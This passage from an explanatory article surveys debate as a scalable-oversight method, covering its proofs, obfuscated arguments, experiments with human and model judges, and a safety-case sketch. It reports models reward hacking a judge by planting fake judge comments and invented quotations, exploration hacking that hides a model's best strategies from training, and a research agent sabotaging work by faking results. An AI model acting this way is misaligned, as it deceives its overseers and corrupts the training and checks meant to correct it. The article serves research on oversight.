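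The number of human queries is "constant" in the sense that it depends on K and not on the length of the task. The constant in the proof is enormous. The printed protocol sets *d* = 150K and has the judge collect 192 × *d*² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question. For K = 1 this is

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number is so high because the raters' share has to match Alice's figure to within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Even then, the proof guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate can raise it. These numbers made the proof convenient to write and don't predict how many queries a real debate would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version has different constants, which they advise trusting if in doubt. The growth with K matters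 more than the constant. Doubling K quadruples the number of queries, so the unstable plan with 100 studies would need about 4,000 times as many as a plan with K = 1.

### Why the proof sidesteps obfuscation

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check one by one given enough time. Bob can test every step too, so Alice cannot hide an error. Barnes and Christiano had already seen that this would work. When a commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first, the reply was that this was close to how debate might run in practice, but that it covered only arguments short enough to write down. The 2023 proof adds exact figures for the work required and a way to handle variable judgments, but it does not restore the original hope of trusting a huge argument after looking at one path through it.

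*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the proof, explains why writing out the full argument may be infeasible. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and justifying the shortcut in steps that people can judge could take as many steps as there are items in that data. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and each takes 1,000 human-sized steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. Alice would need only 2,000 if she wrote out her own 1,000 steps and then the 1,000 that justify the one Bob challenged. But Bob must know which step to challenge, and obfuscation returns if Alice chooses steps that neither of them can assess.

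The proof has two other limits. It requires debaters to predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether rougher predictions would be enough. It allows for random variation among raters but not for systematic error, so if most raters share a mistaken idea of what makes a study flawed, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

### Protocols since 2023

The 2024 follow-up explored a way for Bob to expose a bluff. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and question a fresh copy of Alice about the product, whose factors he would already know. This method fails for some cryptographic puzzles, where making up a solved example is as hard as solving a given one.

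*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that Bob find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns points if she is right, and a person judges the last claim.

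Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick, it is off by at most one percentage point. She gains very little because she does not know where he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Finding them takes a multiple of Alice's computation, but the multiple grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is already about a billion.

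An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100. If the only available arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks with every level of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in the last round.

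The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as authors. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

*Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent. In a comment on the post, Barnes admired the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She and Christiano had described the difficulty of telling an honest argument from an obfuscated one. She objected that the new protocol did not do this for their examples, and that rejecting every suspicious argument had always been possible.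 Irving agreed with her. The corrected version kept the title, although the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

Debate also relies on two equally able models, at least one of which argues honestly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) questions whether this is realistic and proposes protocols with a single prover. One works when a small share of wrong human answers cannot change the result, because the judge can then spot-check the answers. If errors in 1% of the answers cannot change the result, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks. Another works when the black box is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to do that for human judgment.

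*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on prover-estimator debate. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob first checks ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors, and she loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he does not need to know which subclaim is false.

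Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, when in fact most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so a randomly chosen one has about a one in four chance of being false. If each paper's claim rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, the full tree ends in 970,299 claims. One debate follows a single path and catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/64. About 300 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it 99% of the time. The 2023 protocol would need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

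The guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. For an argument with *d* levels, the number of queries, counting Bob's own predictions of human answers, must grow in proportion to ρ^*d*. When every subclaim has to be true, this is as much work as checking the whole tree.

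Speaking about obfuscated arguments, Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." His interviewer, Tom Reed, dates the recording to 29 June 2026. Li and colleagues' paper cites a July preprint, so they finished it after the interview. Their protocol solves the problem in theory for stable arguments. Irving's assessment still holds for arguments that depend on every step, such as long proofs, and the new lower bound rules out a cleverer protocol of the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest that giving Bob the ability to solve the same problems as Alice might help, as might weakening the black-box assumption. They consider it implausible that anyone could drop the assumption entirely, since this would mean reading the code of human judgment.

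## Whether debate leads judges to the truth

A debater wins by persuading the judge. The protocols that deal with obfuscated arguments all end by asking a person a small question, and they assume that people usually answer such questions correctly. If judges instead reward arguments that sound confident or match what they already believe, training will produce debaters that are good at making such arguments.

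### The persuasion objection

Irving and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2018, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They had tried to make the game less adversarial, for example by rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but this seemed to make the problem worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so debaters rewarded for agreeing could settle on the same lie. They also pointed out that ordinary training already teaches systems to fool whatever rewards them.

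Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may never get to defend that premise.

They answered that judges only have to pass some threshold of skill, above which the debaters' abilities are the main limit on what a debate can settle. They imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute down to one inference, and the judge can check whether the conclusion follows from the agreed premises without knowing what the terms mean.

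Whether people pass the threshold is an empirical question. If they do not, Irving and colleagues suggested training the judges, taking a majority vote of several, giving more weight to the better ones, or keeping to questions that people judge well. They were less sure how to handle conclusions that rest on many lines of evidence. Alice can summarise how she weighed the evidence and Bob can attack any part of the summary, but this may not work when the considerations do not simply add up.

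The threshold argument also seems to need factored cognition, the assumption that hard questions break into parts people can judge. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) asked whether debate could work without it. He assumed instead that every bad argument has a flaw somebody could explain to the judge, and that the same is true of every bad explanation. In his version of the game, the judge rules on each statement as it comes. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation, loses two when refuted, and may concede at any time.

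In his example, a person asks what to do with $100 they have found. One AI says to buy a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office. The judge is convinced until the first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues hardly eat doughnuts. The second AI has gained one point and lost two, so it would have done better to concede at the start. If debaters lost only one point for being refuted, they would always object, even with a lie, because the debate might end before the lie was refuted.

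Demski admitted that honesty might be only one of several equilibria if there is a convincing false reply to everything. In the comments, Rohin Shah argued that Demski still relied on the factored cognition assumption, because if good refutations always exist and the debaters can find them, the refutations form a tree of steps that a person can check. Debate needs only a weak version of this assumption, in which the tree exists and the debaters find it, while amplification needs a stronger one because the person has to find the tree. Demski later conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring.

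The AI researcher Richard Ngo once thought debate was impractical because arguments between people so often fail to reach the truth. He changed his mind around the time of the physics experiments. He thought that losing one point would be good evidence against the whole case of a debater much stronger than a human, since such a debater could foresee most replies, whereas it is only weak evidence against the rest of a human's case. Obfuscated arguments in physics did not discourage him, because the problems sometimes confused people with doctorates in the subject and the debaters could not test predictions. He also thought debate could be useful without extracting everything a model knows, since it only has to be reliable enough to reveal a coming catastrophe for people to prevent it.

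One commenter replied that people's ability to recognise good arguments developed in response to arguments from other people, and would fail against a much more powerful search for persuasive ones. Similarly, early search engines ranked pages by how often they contained a keyword, which worked until spammers began writing pages to exploit it. Ngo broadly agreed, but hoped that debate would work long enough to help researchers find a better method.

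### Mistakes that judges share

Doubly-efficient debate does not protect against mistakes that most judges share. Hilton and Irving (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overwrite the human answers to up to 1% of questions of his choice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds whichever answers he changes. To keep Bob consistent, a saved copy of him decides which answers to overwrite, as in cross-examination.

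It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a percentage of. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within the other 1%. Commenters also objected that nobody can measure the error rate on questions that have no answer key, and that Bob might use his whole allowance to strike out every answer on a single topic. One suggestion was to set the allowance by usefulness rather than by how often people are wrong, raising it until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little.

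### Early tests and the hidden text

Several early tests used QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues showed human judges arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Neither one round of arguments nor a second round of counterarguments significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by hiding the text from the judge. The human debaters could read and quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which one person argues for an assigned answer. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit.

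By 2024 AI debaters were good enough to help judges. Khan and colleagues had models argue about a text that the judges, which were weaker models, could not read. Quanta Magazine reports that the judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised for persuasion, and 54% of the time without debate. Michael (2024) described a follow-up in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. His group trained the debaters and also trained a judge to have well-calibrated confidence. Debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

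Hiding the text from the judge makes debate easier to test, because it gives the debaters an advantage even when they are no cleverer than the judge. But it also means a debater can help just by finding and quoting the right passage. Such a test shows that opponents bring out evidence, which is useful, but it does not show that judges can follow the reasoning of a system that thinks better than they do.

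In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. The questions covered mathematics, programming, logic and images, as well as texts that only the debaters could read. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

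Debate did better against consultancy, but consultancy can be an unfairly weak comparison because a consultant assigned an answer must often defend a false one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran versions in which a debater or consultant chose its own answer.

### One critic and a judge who checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both the hidden text and the assigned answers. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem and defended it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model could agree or disagree with the first. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one grid of colours into another.

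The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, as a share of its correct verdicts in a reviewed set.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
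| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not tell whether these conditions or general differences in ability explained the results. A simpler prompt cut the first gain in the table to 7.3 points.

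Most of the benefit came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. One critique was enough in the successful pairings, where judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when the researchers removed the later speeches. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap with debate.

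### Training with an opponent

Those judges only labelled finished answers. Debate is meant as a training method, and training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate in training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model as the judge. Reward hacking means earning the judge's approval without doing the task well.

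The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both debaters, Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

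Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by inserting comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, she did so in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than how high the peak is, because on a task without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training.

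Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up 2.1 of the 4.7 points between that and the result without debate, or about 45%. Accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why it did not get closer to 77.3%.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques, and in early runs he won almost every debate by writing at length. The team had to limit his critiques to 50–150 words, which also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. They think debate training teaches players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

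When the team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal from Alice helped, although rebuttals had made no difference in the May experiments. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction and her accuracy recovered, but a model that has learned to deceive would be a much harder test.

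A separate experiment suggests that the difficulty of persuading this judge limits what the critic can do. Bob quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained him on the correct labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

All of this work was in mathematics, where a false step contradicts something definite. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper, note that even programming has requirements no test can check, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. On such questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a valid objection from one that only sounds convincing.

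### People compared with models

The August study used no human judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also give a wrong answer when asked how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

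After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate result supports the 2018 hope that argument can overcome belief bias, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a return towards the average.

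Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the 2018 suggestion of using more than one judge. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's change from 85.3% to 78.9% was not significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges had little to gain because their training had already covered many of the facts. In panels made of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched away from a correct answer more often than from a wrong one. This happened in discussion after the debate, so it is better evidence about conformity among identical judges than about the debate game.

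### What the tests have not covered

The results since 2022 are fairly consistent. Debate helps when the debaters can supply something the judge lacks, such as a hidden passage or an error the judge would have missed, and the judge can use it properly. Judges gain little if they already know the answer, and nothing reliable if they accept the critic's claims without checking them. In training, an opponent can also help by making the judge harder to mislead, provided that the opponent does not learn to mislead the judge first.

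None of the debates in the 2026 experiments went beyond three turns a side, and none had the debaters narrow a large dispute through many levels of subclaims. In theory, that narrowing lets a weak judge supervise a much stronger system, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often obfuscated arguments would arise. The closest test remains the physics debates between people, which went badly.

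Questions without a checkable answer are even harder to study, because researchers cannot easily tell whether the judge was right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on these questions because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, a debater could present five studies as independent evidence when they all rely on the same faulty dataset, and an opponent who attacks them one at a time may never make the shared flaw clear.

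### What a safety case would need

Even if debate reliably favours the truth, a developer still has to show that a particular system is safe to use. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 sketch of such an argument concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Under the proposal of Buhl, the developer must defend four claims:

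1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The experiments on judges bear mainly on the second claim. For that claim to hold, the protocol must also defeat obfuscated arguments, and human judgments must be free of large systematic errors. Buhl expects that getting good human judgments will be among the hardest parts.

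The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use its best objection, and training would appear to have finished when it had not. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out, but proposed methods include examining the model's internals and training a new opponent against a fixed debater to see whether it finds weaknesses that the old opponent did not exploit.

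To support the third claim, developers would keep running debates about the agent's actions and retraining it during use. The fourth claim depends on the setting. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% of them are bad, each run contains about ten bad actions. That is tolerable only if sabotage would take many more than that and the agent cannot coordinate with its later runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this coordination.

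Buhl concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even with better techniques, it would apply only where a few bad actions cannot do great harm, because retraining the agent after a disastrous action would be too late.
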